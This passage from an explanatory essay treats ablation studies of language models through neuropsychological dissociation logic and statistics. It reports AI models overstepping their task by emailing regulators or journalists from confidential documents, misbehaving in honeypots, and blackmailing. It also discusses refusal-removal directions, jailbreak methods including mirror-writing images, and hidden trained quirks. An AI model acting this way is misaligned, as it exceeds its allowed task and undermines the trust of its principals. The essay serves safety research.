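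In later work with larger networks, published in 1995, the double dissociations became single ones. The networks lost the exceptions and kept the rule, much as the small network did when they shrank all its connections. Bullinaria's explanation is that training on one regular item also improves the others, so the network learns regular items sooner and more securely, and it takes more damage to lose them. The 400-unit network above would show the same pattern if task II needed only 5 points. Removing a random 40% of the units would leave both totals near 6, so the network would fail task I and succeed at task II. Random damage would almost never make it fail task II and succeed at task I.

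Bullinaria argues that this result agrees with Plaut's, although the two seem to contradict each other. Plaut damaged two particular places that contribute unequally to the two kinds of word, and the only dispute is whether to call those places modules. Bullinaria would rather researchers avoided that word. The number of hidden units also matters, because avoiding the artefacts of small networks can take tens or even hundreds of times as many as a task requires.

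Bullinaria did find one way to get a crossover from damage spread over a fully distributed network. The exceptions had to appear in training about 30 times as often as the regular items, which roughly made up for their irregularity. The crossover also depended on comparing two kinds of damage, removing units and removing connections. These methods can therefore have different effects, although modellers have often assumed that they are equivalent, according to *On Simulating Neural Damage in Connectionist Networks* (Guest, Caso and Cooper, 2020).

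Language models are much larger than any of these networks, but that doesn't guarantee that every behaviour is widely distributed. In Qwen2.5 3B, removing a single direction eliminated most refusals. Removing a training ingredient is also very different from random damage. A data set of refusals will affect the parameters that matter for refusing more than it affects other parameters, so removing it is closer to removing all the copies of unit 1. Bullinaria and Chater's result therefore gives little reason to think that a crossover between two training ablations reveals separate modules.

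### Glymour's question

In *On the Methods of Cognitive Neuropsychology* (1994), the philosopher Clark Glymour asked more generally which cognitive architectures investigators can distinguish using patterns of deficit. He represents a theory of the mind as a diagram of boxes and arrows, and brain damage as the deletion of some of them. Each patient's profile is the set of abilities that remain. A method of inference succeeds if, whichever diagram is correct, it eventually reaches that diagram and never abandons it. The investigator may not know when the method has reached the correct diagram, because the next patient could always have a new profile.

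Glymour's main example has two inputs, say heard and written words, and two outputs, speech and writing. That gives four abilities: repeating a heard word, writing it down, reading a written word aloud and copying it. In one diagram, each ability has its own route, so any combination of losses is possible. In another, all four routes pass through a shared hub. Under that diagram, a patient who can still repeat and copy must have both inputs, both outputs and the hub intact, and so has all four abilities. A patient who has lost only the ability to write down heard words therefore rules out the hub diagram.

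For a set of six such diagrams, Glymour gives a method that always succeeds. The investigator picks a diagram that allows every profile seen so far, unless another diagram does so with a narrower set of profiles. The method fails if the set includes a diagram that differs from one of the six only by an extra box along existing routes. Those two diagrams allow the same profiles, so no patient's profile could help the investigator choose between them.

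This reasoning assumes that damage to a box destroys every ability that depends on it. In a distributed network, slight damage may destroy only the ability that relies on the box most. If writing down heard words relies most on the hub, a patient with slight hub damage may lose only that ability, which is the same loss that was supposed to rule the hub out. Any of the four abilities could be the one that relies most on the hub, so the loss of any one of them alone is compatible with a hub. Glymour concludes that trying to identify the structure is "hopeless" unless the investigator already knows how much each ability relies on each box.

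Partial damage also weakens the conclusion an investigator can draw from a double dissociation, because two abilities can dissociate even if both use the same two modules. Glymour shows that the investigator can still infer that two distinct modules exist, each involved in one of the abilities, but not that either ability could work without the other's module.

Glymour says an investigator needs to know how much each task demands of a mechanism. Researchers who study language models can measure this by gradually disabling a mechanism in a finished network and recording how quickly each test score falls. But training ablations don't meet two of his other assumptions. He supposes that every possible set of deletions eventually occurs in some patient, whereas researchers can remove only the ingredients that a training recipe contains. He also assumes subtractivity (that damage adds nothing new),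 which is hard to defend for a retrained network.

### From ingredient to mechanism, and from mechanism to behaviour

Scoville knew roughly which tissue he had removed from HM, and the difficult question was what that tissue did. Someone who leaves out a data set knows exactly which text is missing, but not which parts of the network that text would have changed. A training ingredient affects a test score in two steps. Training turns the ingredient into mechanisms in the network, and those mechanisms produce the behaviour that the test measures.

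Either mapping can be many-to-many. Suppose a model has two relevant mechanisms, one for recognising harm and one for caution. Resistance to jailbreaks increases with both. Good choices in dilemmas increase with recognition but decrease with caution, because an overcautious model fails to act when it should. Suppose also that the recipe includes refusal examples and ethical comments, with these effects in points:

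| Ingredient | Recognition of harm | Caution | Resistance to jailbreaks | Good choices in dilemmas |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal examples | +5 | +5 | +10 | 0 |
| Ethical comments | +5 | −5 | 0 | +10 |

Each ingredient changes both mechanisms, and each mechanism affects both behaviours, but researchers who run the two ablations see only the last two columns. Removing the refusal examples lowers resistance to jailbreaks by 10 points and doesn't affect the dilemmas, while removing the comments affects only the dilemmas. From such a clean double dissociation, researchers would naturally but wrongly conclude that each ingredient installs its own mechanism for its own behaviour. The zeros don't show that an ingredient left the underlying mechanisms unchanged. The refusal examples, for instance, changed both of the mechanisms that the dilemmas depend on, but the two changes cancelled out.

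More ablations of the same kind wouldn't solve the problem. Let the matrix A contain the effects of ingredients on mechanisms, and let B contain the effects of mechanisms on behaviours. If effects simply add up, the ablations reveal only the product:

E = AB

For any invertible matrix T, the matrices AT and T⁻¹B have the same product as A and B, so many different pairs of mappings predict exactly the same test scores, however many ingredients and behaviours the researchers include. The scores do set a minimum number of mechanisms. If there were only one, one ingredient's effects would be a constant multiple of the other's. Since (0, 10) is not a multiple of (10, 0), there must be at least two.

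The step that fails is the last one in this argument:

- Removing ingredient X changed behaviour B.
- X therefore affected at least one mechanism that B depends on.
- X therefore installed the mechanism for B.

The first inference is reasonable if the change is larger than chance would produce. The second also requires that B depends on a single mechanism and that X, rather than the rest of the recipe, built it, but test scores alone can't establish either condition.

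In Anthropic's difficult advice data, for example, leaving out the response rewrite made misbehaviour in the honeypots far more common, so the rewrite affected something that this behaviour depends on. It may have improved the model's ethical reasoning, made the model more willing to leave decisions to humans, or both. It may also have strengthened a mechanism that pretraining had already built. The ablation can't distinguish between these possibilities, which lead to different predictions about other situations.

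### *ToolAlignBench*: weaker refusals, fewer reports

The same mechanism can also affect behaviour differently in different models. *ToolAlignBench* (Keluskar, Bhattacharjee and Liu, 2026) asked models to summarise a company's confidential documents and write internal logs. In 64 of the 128 scenarios, the documents revealed wrongdoing, such as the distribution of expired medicine. The models had tools for sending email and for exporting, changing or deleting files, and some emailed regulators or journalists to report the company. The paper then tested publicly available versions of four open models that other developers had modified to refuse less often.

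These are the results for the scenarios with wrongdoing. The last two columns cover any action the benchmark counts as misaligned, including outside reports.

| Model | Outside reports, original | Outside reports, refusals weakened | Any misaligned action, original | Any misaligned action, refusals weakened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma | 43.4% | 6.9% | 57.8% | 30.9% |
| Mistral | 27.5% | 0.3% | 84.1% | 65.3% |
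| Llama | 17.5% | 18.4% | 61.6% | 86.3% |
| Qwen | 7.2% | 5.0% | 52.5% | 64.1% |

Outside reports fell by 84% in Gemma and by 99% in Mistral, where they went from 88 to one. Each percentage comes from 320 runs. Llama went from 56 reports to 59, which is no detectable change, though some of the Llama figures in the paper's text differ from those in its tables. Qwen's drop from 23 to 16 could easily be due to chance.

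If the weakening affected only refusals, then whatever makes Gemma and Mistral refuse harmful requests also helps make them report wrongdoing. A developer might want the first behaviour but not the second. Keluskar and colleagues count outside reports as misaligned because the model's job was limited to internal logging, but they accept that people may want such reports in many contexts. An ingredient that strengthened this shared mechanism would make a model look safer on a jailbreak test and less safe on this benchmark.

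Keluskar and colleagues go further and say that comparing the two versions isolates the contribution of safety training. This claim is too strong, because the weakened versions may differ from the originals in other ways. Across all 128 scenarios, for example, the weakened Qwen completed its logging task in 74.8% of runs, compared with 97.3% for the original. If safety training strengthened a general concern about harm, but the weakening disrupted only part of that concern, the comparison would understate what safety training contributed.

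The Llama result has at least two explanations. Llama's outside reports may not depend on the mechanism behind its refusals, or the weakening may have been less thorough than in Gemma. None of the study's four rates measures refusals, so the results can't distinguish between these explanations. Either way, someone who had tested only Gemma would have been wrong to expect the same result from Llama. Llama's other misaligned actions increased, which shows that an intervention aimed at refusals can also have large effects on other behavior.

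### Cleaner neurons

Research on individual neurons in 2026 has made language models look less distributed than most researchers had thought. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found that neurons in one of the main types of layer already describe a model's activity as sparsely as sparse autoencoders do. These autoencoders are extra networks that re-describe the activity using many features, only a few of which are active at a time. Researchers trained them because the standard view was that a typical neuron mixes unrelated concepts.

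In October, Nick Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that individual neurons are mostly understandable. Cammarata estimates that roughly 90% of the neurons in one open language model have one main function, counting positive and negative activations separately. Anthropic's *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, published in November, reports that a neuron rarely contributes two unrelated concepts at once.

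These findings weaken the premise that each unit carries many unrelated pieces of information. If they hold for most models, disabling a neuron is more selective than that premise implies, and component ablations are easier to interpret. These ablations are still not perfectly selective. If a neuron has one function when its activation is positive and another when it is negative, disabling it removes both. A neuron that contributes one concept at a time may also contribute different concepts at different times.

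The mapping from mechanisms to behaviour would still be many-to-many even if every neuron responded to only one thing. A neuron that responds only to descriptions of harm could contribute to refusals, choices in dilemmas and reports to regulators. Each unit in the four-unit network could be this specific, and removing units 1 and 4 would still produce the same crossover. Many neurons may also each carry a small part of a single concept.

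The locality assumption can fail even when each neuron has a single job. *Local representations without the locality assumption* (1994), a commentary on Farah's article, argued that psychologists could reject the assumption without accepting that representations are distributed. The same applies to language models, because a neuron with a single job gets its input from other neurons, and disabling those can change what it does.

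The findings also describe finished networks, so they don't show which training data gave a neuron its function. But they could help researchers study the two mappings separately. Suppose a team suspects that refusal examples install a mechanism for recognising harm. They could look for neurons that do this in the full model, gradually disable them and see which behaviours change. They could then train a model without the refusal examples and look for neurons with the same function. If the new model had them and they worked just as well, the refusal examples weren't needed to install the mechanism, even if the attack success rate rose sharply. This test works only if the retrained model recognises harm similarly enough for the researchers to find the corresponding neurons.

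## Why a retrained model is not the old model minus a part

A retrained model may have nothing that corresponds to a particular neuron in the original, because it learned everything again from different data. Training ablations therefore break the assumption that damage only removes parts of a system. The neuropsychologist Max Coltheart calls this assumption subtractivity, and Alfonso Caramazza calls it transparency.

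The subtractivity assumption allows for recovery. A patient who can no longer do a task in the usual way may learn another way and even reach a normal score. As Davies points out, this fits the assumption if the patient only makes new use of components that were already there. A model retrained from scratch has no old components to reuse. The original and retrained models at least start from the same pretrained network if researchers remove an ingredient from post-training, but they may share only their architecture and the rest of the data if the ingredient is removed from pretraining.

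### Damage before and after learning

Psychologists faced this problem when studying children. Some adults with brain injuries can read familiar words but not invented ones. The usual explanation is that the injury destroyed a route that converts letters into sounds and spared the routes that recognise whole words. Some children with no brain injury have the same difficulty, and researchers proposed that their letter-to-sound route had failed to develop while the others had developed normally. Thomas and Karmiloff-Smith (2002), in *Are developmental disorders like cases of adult brain damage?*, call the assumption that everything else develops normally "Residual Normality". They argue that researchers usually took it for granted, although the rest of a developing mind might well adapt to the missing part.

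To see how learning changes the effects of early damage, researchers trained a network to form the past tense of 500 verbs in an artificial language, 410 of them regular. They damaged some copies of the network before training and others after.

| Kind of damage | Before or during training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Removing enough connections to lower accuracy on regular verbs to about 90% | 80% of connections | 2.5% of connections |
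| Adding random noise to the hidden units | no learning at a noise level of 0.2 | some accuracy left at 0.7 |
| Making units respond more sharply to their input | little effect | accuracy on exceptions fell from 100% to 30% |

Removing connections from a network before training reduces only its capacity, and it learns what it can with the connections that remain, whereas removing them after training also removes what they store. But learning doesn't repair every kind of damage. Noise did far more harm during training than afterwards, because the network never received reliable examples to learn from.

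The timing of the damage also changed the pattern of errors. Networks with noise throughout training got 90% of regular verbs and 69% of exceptions right. Networks given enough noise after training to lower their score on regular verbs to 87% still got 79% of exceptions right. The same type of damage therefore produced a larger dissociation between the two kinds of verb when it was present throughout training.

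In a second simulation, Thomas and Karmiloff-Smith gave a network two routes from input to output, one direct and one through hidden units. In normal training, the network came to rely more on the direct route for regular verbs and more on the hidden units for exceptions. When the researchers damaged one route before training, the intact route took over part of its work, and accuracy fell somewhat on every kind of verb. Such networks change their connections in response to errors, so once one route gives the right answer, little error remains to train the other. If the first route is damaged, more error remains, and the second route learns to correct it. Language models also learn by reducing error, so if one training ingredient is removed, another that teaches something similar could easily take over from it.

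Networks with early damage were also more vulnerable to further damage, even when they had reached a reasonable level of performance. If this holds for language models, an ablated model with an unchanged attack success rate could still lose its safety more easily than the full model during later fine-tuning. Researchers could check this with little compute by giving the full and ablated models the same further training.

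Whether children's minds adapt in this way is disputed. *Commentary on Thomas* agrees that learning after early damage shapes the undamaged parts too. But *How connectionist simulations fail to account for developmental disorders in children* (2003) replies that no developmental disorder provides evidence of a fundamentally different architecture, and that the available evidence supports Residual Normality. Thomas and Karmiloff-Smith themselves describe conditions under which Residual Normality would hold. In one network, for example, one route tracks where an object is and the other identifies what it is. Neither could compensate for the other because each lacks the information to do the other's job. Training data for language models is rarely divided so cleanly, since many documents and conversations could teach a model something about harm.

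### What happens when geneticists remove a gene

Geneticists have direct evidence of compensation. About two-thirds of the mouse genes tested cause no prominent abnormality when both copies stop working, according to *Compensatory gene expression potentially rescues impaired brain development in Kit mutant mice*. One explanation is that other genes can perform the same function.

*Genetic compensation*, a review, describes mice that make proteins normally despite lacking *Rpl22*, a gene that codes for part of the cell's protein-making machinery. The protein from this gene normally suppresses a closely related gene, *Rpl22l1*, which becomes more active and compensates when *Rpl22* is missing. *Rpl22* therefore plays a part in making proteins in a normal mouse, even though mice without it make proteins normally. The two-route network behaved similarly, because each route's success had limited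 what the other learned.

Geneticists can also knock a gene down, which means reducing its product in an otherwise normal organism. The two methods often give different results. *Beyond Mendelian Inheritance* describes a zebrafish gene whose knockdown caused severe blood vessel defects, while fish with a mutated version of the gene developed working blood vessels and could reproduce. *The neuronal migration hypothesis of dyslexia* cites an estimate that knockdowns and mutants differ in about 80% of zebrafish cases.

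Such a mismatch may come from compensation, or from the knockdown chemical affecting something besides its target gene. To check for such side effects, geneticists apply the knockdown to the mutant, which has no working gene left to suppress. The zebrafish mutants resisted it, so the defects in normal fish probably came from losing the gene's product, for which the mutants had a substitute. *Genetic characterization of candidate ecdysteroid kinases in Drosophila melanogaster* applied the same test to a fruit fly gene and concluded that side effects of the knockdown, rather than compensation, might explain its mismatch.

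A training ablation is like a gene knockout, and a component ablation is like a knockdown. Suppose that disabling one direction in the full model's activations eliminates most refusals, but retraining without the refusal examples eliminates few. Researchers could disable the same direction in the retrained model. If the model still refuses, it has probably learned to refuse another way. If it stops refusing, it still relies on that direction. The parallel with genetics is imperfect because a geneticist targets the same gene both times, whereas these experiments remove a data set in one case and disable a direction in the other. The direction may also have changed in the retrained model.

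Google DeepMind suspected something like compensation when dropping the role-play prompts barely affected its model's blackmail.

### What the leave-one-out effect still measures

A leave-one-out effect is still valid when the remaining ingredients compensate for the missing one. It measures how the score changes when developers remove an ingredient and retrain, including that compensation, but not what the ingredient contributed to the original model.

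Suppose a model resists 90% of attacks, and resistance falls to 30% when researchers disable a mechanism it learned from one data set. A model retrained without that data set still resists 85%, because it has learned to refuse from other examples. A developer deciding whether to leave out the data set should use the 5-point difference. Someone who wants to know why the original model refuses should pay more attention to the 60-point difference, if disabling the mechanism had no important side effects.

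A small leave-one-out effect is therefore poor evidence that an ingredient contributed little to the original model. A large effect is better evidence that the ingredient contributed, because it means the rest of the recipe did not fully make up for its absence. But removing the ingredient may also have led the retrained model to learn something harmful that the original never learned, as can happen when a model falls back on patterns from pretraining.

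### The same data at a different time

If learning determines what a missing ingredient does, the effect should depend on when during learning the ingredient is missing. The psychologist Dorothy Bishop, whom Thomas and Karmiloff-Smith discuss, gives the example of a hypothesis about children with specific language impairment. It holds that trouble telling sounds apart at a crucial age leaves a lasting language problem, even if that trouble later disappears.

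In *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?*, Sam, Goyal and colleagues (2026) tested when to add safety data, using models with 1.7 billion parameters and 600 billion tokens of pretraining. The safety data included harmful web pages rewritten to explain the dangers, and conversations in which an assistant refuses a request. In some runs they also inserted a special marker into harmful text. They introduced this data at the start, after 20% or 60% of pretraining, or never. Until then, the models trained only on text that had passed a safety filter.

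With ordinary sampling, the safest pretrained models were those first trained on the safety data after 20% or 60% of pretraining, and the least safe was the one never trained on it. Leaving the data out of only the first fifth of pretraining therefore made the model safer than including it from the start, so it makes little sense to ask how much safety the data contributed without specifying when it was used.

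The best time to introduce the safety data also depended on how the researchers generated the answers. Introducing it at the start worked best with a search method that considers several continuations and discards those most likely to lead to the marker for harmful text. Sam and colleagues suggest that the model needs long training to associate the marker reliably with harm. Earlier safety data also made it easier for a simple classifier to separate harmful from harmless text using the model's activations. With ordinary sampling, though, the models with the clearest separation weren't the safest.

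The models differed in more than safety. The one trained on safety data from the start answered 12.7% of trivia questions correctly, compared with 5.8% for the one first trained on safety data after 60% of pretraining. This makes it hard to describe them as one model with a safety component and another without it.

The experiment can't fully separate timing from quantity, because a model that starts seeing safety data later also sees less of it. Sam and colleagues acknowledge this but point out that more safety data didn't consistently make the models safer. That rules out the explanation that more is always better, but there could still be a best amount, whatever the timing. A cleaner design would give each model the same amount of safety data in a different part of pretraining, for example the first, middle or last 40%.

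Luck in a single training run could also explain the result. The error bands on the attack success rates cover "5 seeds", but the appendix describes averaging over five samples, so the seeds seem to be five rounds of sampled answers from one model. Each pretraining run took six or seven days on 32 high-end graphics processors, or about 5,000 processor-hours, so repeating all of them would be expensive.

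### Equal scores, different insides

Two models with the same score may have reached it differently. People with Williams syndrome, a genetic condition that impairs spatial reasoning, score in the normal range on standard tests of face recognition. But Thomas and Karmiloff-Smith describe closer tests in which people with the syndrome did better with faces that a single feature could identify than with faces that they could recognise only from the arrangement of features. Other participants showed no such difference. These results cast doubt on some psychologists' conclusion, based on the normal scores, that the ability had developed normally.

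In *The Model Organism Lottery*, Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) compared models that behaved alike but had learned the behaviour in different ways. They trained 61 models of about a billion parameters to have one of three harmless quirks, such as mentioning submarines whenever a conversation turned to the military. Some models learned their quirk by imitating example answers, some from documents that mentioned it indirectly, and others through preference training. The researchers adjusted the training so that models with the same quirk showed it about equally often.

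The researchers then tried to discover each quirk from the model's activations, using four detection methods. One was an activation oracle, a language model trained to answer questions about another model's activations. The activations came from prompts unrelated to the quirk. Success varied widely with the training method, and the ranking of the training methods changed from quirk to quirk. Quirks blended into a model's normal preference training were usually among the hardest to find.

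The contrast was even larger for models that learned a quirk by imitating the answers of a model that had it. The oracle identified the quirk in these models 16.3% of the time, on average, compared with 41.1% in models of the same architecture that had learned it directly. Changing the order of the training data made little difference, which suggests that chance in training doesn't explain the results. But Szablewski and colleagues tested this only with false beliefs about baking cakes, a quirk that was hard to detect in most of the models.

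A quirk may be harder to detect in one model than in another even if both produce it by the same mechanism. Szablewski and colleagues suggest that quirks may be easier to detect in directly trained models because the unnatural training text leaves a trace, which could be unrelated to how the model produces the quirk. Still, the models' activations differed in ways that didn't show in their behaviour, so an unchanged safety score is weak evidence that removing an ingredient left a model's internals unchanged.

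### Do two runs of one recipe agree?

Universality is the assumption that healthy minds share one arrangement of components. Davies notes that the components may work better in some people than in others, within the normal range, but that a missing one would count as an abnormality. For language models, the corresponding question is whether two runs of the same recipe produce models that are alike in the ways that matter.

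Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026), in *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, tested this with 25 sets of pretraining data. For each set, they took three models pretrained with different seeds and safety-trained two copies of each on the same examples in different orders. The resulting 150 models, each with about a billion parameters, answered 3,212 jailbreak prompts 20 times each. For each pair of models, the researchers correlated the rates of non-refusal across prompts, correcting for the noise from having only 20 answers per prompt.

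| What differs between the two models | Correlation across prompts |
|---|---|
| Post-training seed only | 0.984 |
| Pretraining seed | 0.811 |
| Pretraining seed and pretraining data | 0.779 |

Two models from one pretraining run were vulnerable to almost the same prompts. Repeating the pretraining reduced this agreement much more than changing the data did. Even when the researchers repeated one pretraining run twice from its original seed, the two new models correlated at just 0.851. They differed only because of tiny variations in how the processors carried out the arithmetic.

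The data had a larger influence on how often the models failed to refuse. It accounted for 49% of the variance in the overall rate, the pretraining run for 32%, and the post-training seed for 19%. Universality is therefore a better assumption for a recipe's average safety than for which attacks succeed. When one kind of jailbreak prompt worked 10 to 20 points better than another on one model, the order reversed only 2.2% of the time in a second model from the same pretraining run, but 25.3% of the time in a model from a different run of the same recipe. If an ablation requires new pretraining, a claim that the ingredient protects against role-play but not persuasion could easily be true of only one run.

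Testing one model per recipe is also an unreliable way to compare the recipes' averages. Chang and colleagues had six models from each of two recipes. When they compared one model from each, the recipe with the less safe six-model average looked safer 23.4% of the time. A single model's rate estimated its recipe's average with a standard error of 3.44 percentage points. The difference between two such models has a standard error of 3.44 × √2, or about 4.9 points, so it would have to exceed about 9.5 points to be significant at the usual 5% level. With three pretraining runs of each recipe, that threshold would fall to about 5.5 points.

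These numbers come from small models and one post-training recipe, and the automatic judge missed many refusals. By its labels, the average non-refusal rate was 52.8%, while an audit suggested 27.8%. With human labels on four models, the gap between pairs that shared a pretraining run and pairs that didn't was smaller but still clear. Nobody has run the same experiment on models of the size that companies deploy, so the exact figures may not carry over. Even so, given these results, the burden of proof is on anyone who attributes a difference of a few points to the recipe after only one run of each.

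### What an error bar covers

An error bar on a safety score can describe uncertainty from the choice of test prompts, from sampling the model's answers, or from the training seed. A different set of prompts would have given a different score, and testing on more prompts reduces this uncertainty. The same model may also answer the same prompt differently each time, so researchers can take more samples or always choose the most likely token. Training again with a different seed would have produced a different model, and only more training runs reduce that uncertainty.

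Suppose an attack succeeds 20% of the time on a test of 500 prompts, with one answer to each. Uncertainty from the choice of prompts and the sampling of answers gives a standard error of about 1.8 points. If results also vary between training seeds with a standard deviation of 4 points, the combined standard error is √(1.8² + 4²), or about 4.4. Using 5,000 prompts would lower it only to about 4.0. Narrow error bars from a large test can therefore greatly understate the uncertainty about a training recipe. The error bars in Tice and colleagues' filtering experiment cover variation across test questions but not across repeated training runs.

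The reverse mistake is to assume that the spread between training seeds also covers uncertainty about new prompts. *Cooking Up Risks* (2026) used three random seeds to train a filter for dangerous food advice, and warns that its standard deviations don't describe uncertainty over new test sets.

*Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) separates variation caused by the training seed from variation caused by randomly sampling answers. The researchers fine-tuned four models, using five seeds for each version, and measured how harmful the answers became. When the models always chose the most likely token, any variation had to come from training. When they sampled with some randomness, both sources contributed, and the scores sometimes varied substantially. Fine-tuning increased harmfulness in every case, so the direction of the effect was much more consistent than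 its size.

Other measurements vary very little between seeds. *DACE* (2026) compared two methods of safety training on the same 7-billion-parameter chat model, with three seeds each. On two sets of jailbreaks, the standard deviations of the attack success rate were between 0.18 and 1.55 points. The methods differed by 12.83 points on one set and 4.01 on the other, so variation between seeds is unlikely to explain either difference.

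All of those runs started from the same finished model, however, so the differences between them don't include variation from earlier stages of training. In Chang and colleagues' data, the post-training seed accounted for 19 of the 51 percentage points of variance that the pretraining data didn't explain. A researcher who repeated only post-training would therefore find a standard deviation about 0.6 times as large as the full one. Repeating only post-training is appropriate if the ingredient belongs to that stage, but if it belongs to pretraining, the repeated runs have to include pretraining too.

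### One ablated run against five full runs

Neuropsychologists often have one patient and a small control group. Researchers who can afford several runs of the full recipe but only one ablated run are in the same position, and they can use the same statistics. John Crawford and David Howell proposed a suitable test in 1998:

t = (x − m) / (s√((n + 1)/n))

Here x is the patient's score, m and s are the mean and standard deviation of the controls, and n is the number of controls. The result has n − 1 degrees of freedom. The factor (n + 1)/n accounts for uncertainty in both the new score and the mean of the controls. If scores vary between runs with variance σ², the new score has variance σ² and the mean of the controls has variance σ²/n, so their difference has variance σ²(n + 1)/n. An ordinary one-sample t-test treats the patient's score as a constant with no variance, as the CBU statistics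 Wiki's *Comparing a single (patient) score to controls* explains.

Suppose five runs of the full recipe have attack success rates that average 20%, with a standard deviation of 4 points, and one ablated run scores 30%:

t = (30 − 20) / (4√(6/5)) = 10 / 4.38 ≈ 2.28

With 4 degrees of freedom, the two-sided 5% threshold is 2.78, so the result is not significant (p ≈ 0.085). The ablated model would have to score above 32.2% to reach significance. The ordinary one-sample test would divide by 4/√5 instead, giving t = 5.59 and p ≈ 0.005, and the same data would look very convincing. If the researchers had predicted before the experiment that removing the ingredient would make the model less safe, they could use a one-sided test. This result passes the one-sided threshold of 2.13.

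The test assumes that scores from different runs follow a normal distribution and that the ablated recipe varies as much as the full one. Its estimate of the spread is also imprecise, though its high threshold allows for this. With five runs and s = 4, the 95% confidence interval for the true standard deviation is about 2.4 to 11.5. A single full run gives no estimate of the spread, and *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* has only one full run for each of its five recipes.

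Unlike a neuropsychologist, someone who trains models can repeat the ablation, so six runs are better split equally between the full and ablated recipes. If three full runs average 20% and three ablated runs average 30%, both with a standard deviation of 4 points, an ordinary two-sample test gives t = 10 / (4√(2/3)) ≈ 3.06. The degrees of freedom and the threshold are the same as before, but the difference is now statistically significant (p ≈ 0.04). The single-case test is therefore most useful when the full-recipe runs already exist or when an ablated run is unusually expensive.

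### When two scores usually move together

A dissociation between two scores is more surprising when the scores normally rise and fall together. *Quantifying Dissociations in Neuropsychological Research* (Bates, Appelbaum and colleagues, 2003) illustrates this with a police search for someone "very unusual". Charlie's scores on two traits are both extreme, while Fred's are both fairly close to average. If the traits are unrelated, Charlie is the more unusual man. But if they are strongly correlated, Fred is more unusual because his scores don't go together, whereas Charlie, like most people with an extreme score on one trait, also has an extreme score on the other.

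The researchers applied this idea to 157 patients, most of whom had damage to the left side of the brain. They compared the ability to name objects with the ability to name actions, which many psychologists expect to dissociate. If the two were independent, about 79 patients should have been above average on one and below average on the other, but only 20 were. The correlation between the tests was 0.84, which would predict about 29 such patients if scores were normally distributed. No patient met a stricter definition, which required scoring one standard deviation above the mean on one test and one below it on the other.

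The same reasoning applies to safety scores across seeds. Suppose that attack success and misaligned choices in dilemmas each have a standard deviation of 4 points between runs of the full recipe, and that removing an ingredient raises attack success by 6 points but leaves misaligned choices unchanged. If the two scores vary independently, their difference has a standard deviation of 5.7 points, so a gap of 6 is unremarkable. If they correlate at 0.84, that standard deviation falls to 2.3 points, and the gap is 2.7 times as large. Even then, the single-case test with five control runs gives t ≈ 2.42, below the two-sided threshold of 2.78.

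Researchers therefore need several full-recipe runs to judge a dissociation, because one run can't show how the scores vary together. They also need reliable tests, because unreliable measures lower the correlation between scores and increase the risk of false dissociations, as Bates and colleagues point out. For example, scores on a jailbreak test with few prompts could appear to dissociate from scores on a test of dilemmas just because the jailbreak scores are noisy.

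Bates and colleagues recommend using a large group of patients for comparison rather than healthy people, because healthy people make so few errors that their scores hardly vary. Well-trained models can cause the same problem. If all five full-recipe runs have attack success rates between 0% and 1%, the estimated spread will be tiny, almost any change will look extreme, and the correlation with other scores will be nearly uninformative.

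## Ingredients that act together, and dividing the credit

A training ablation measures an ingredient's effect only within one recipe, even with many seeds and precise tests. The same ingredient may have a larger, smaller or opposite effect in another recipe. Two ingredients interact when the effect of one depends on whether the other is present.

### Two ingredients, four runs

Testing whether ingredients A and B interact takes four recipes: one with neither ingredient, one with only A, one with only B, and one with both. The scores in these invented examples are the percentage of attacks that a model resists.

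| | Neither | A only | B only | Both | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 40 | 60 | 60 | 80 | 0 |
| Redundant | 40 | 80 | 80 | 80 | −40 |
| Jointly necessary | 40 | 40 | 40 | 80 | +40 |
| Reversed | 40 | 60 | 80 | 70 | −30 |

The last column comes from this formula:

interaction = (both − B only) − (A only − neither)

The first bracket is A's leave-one-out effect with its sign changed, and the second is its add-one-in effect. If the interaction is zero, the two brackets are equal, so both experiments give the same answer.

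In the redundant case, removing either ingredient alone changes nothing, so both look harmless to remove. A developer who relied on those ablations and dropped both would see resistance fall from 80% to 40%. In the jointly necessary case, removing either ingredient lowers resistance by the full 40 points, so each appears responsible for the whole gain. The two losses add up to 80 points, twice what the ingredients achieve together.

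Joint necessity has been found in yeast. Kaufman, Keinan and colleagues (2005), in *Quantitative Analysis of Genetic and Neuronal Multi-Perturbation Experiments*, analysed strains that lacked various combinations of five genes involved in surviving ultraviolet light. They summarised the results in a formula in which every contribution to survival requires the gene *RAD18* and at least one of the others. According to the formula, removing *RAD18* from a normal cell lowers survival from 1 to 0, but restoring only *RAD18* to a cell that lacks all five genes does not raise survival.

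In the reversed case, A helps on its own and hurts alongside B. This resembles the Sprague effect in neuroscience, in which a second brain lesion partly or fully restores an ability that the first one disrupted. *Systematic perturbation of an artificial neural network* (Fakhar and Hilgetag, 2022) reports an example in a small network that played the arcade game *Space Invaders*. Removing one unit's connection to itself did more damage than removing any other connection, but it was harmful only while the rest of the unit still worked. Disabling the whole unit, with all 11 of its connections, hardly affected the score.

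### Interactions that depend on the scale

Suppose a model resists 50% of attacks with neither ingredient and 90% with either one alone. Adding both 40-point gains to the original 50% would give an impossible 130%. But the odds of resisting an attack rise from 1 to 9 with either ingredient. If each multiplies the odds by 9 whether or not the other is present, a model with both has odds of 81, so it resists 98.8% of attacks. The second ingredient then adds only 8.8 percentage points where the first added 40, an interaction of −31.2 points. Each ingredient adds the same 2.2 to the log-odds (the logarithm of the odds), so there is no interaction on that scale.

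Changing the scale can also create an interaction. In the independent case in the table, A multiplies the odds by 2.25 on its own and by 2.67 alongside B.

The right scale depends on the purpose. Someone who wants to know how many more harmful answers users will see needs percentage points. Log-odds are often more useful for comparing effects near 0% or 100%, where the score has little room to move. Some interactions appear on both scales. If A has an effect without B, but the opposite effect or exactly none with B, no change of scale that keeps the scores in the same order can remove the interaction. But if a second ingredient adds fewer points when the score is already near the ceiling, that is weak evidence that the two ingredients do the same job.

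### Two stages, both called indispensable

In *Think-Reflect-Revise*, Weng, Lu and colleagues (2025) trained vision-language models to check their own answers. Supervised fine-tuning on 5,000 examples taught a model to reason, answer, compare its answer with a safety policy and then revise the answer. Reinforcement learning then rewarded safe answers, with a weight of 1 for the revised answer and 0.3 for the first. To see what each stage contributed, the researchers tested Qwen2.5-VL-7B, an open model with 7 billion parameters, against three image-based jailbreaks. The most deceptive one shows the harmful request in mirror writing.

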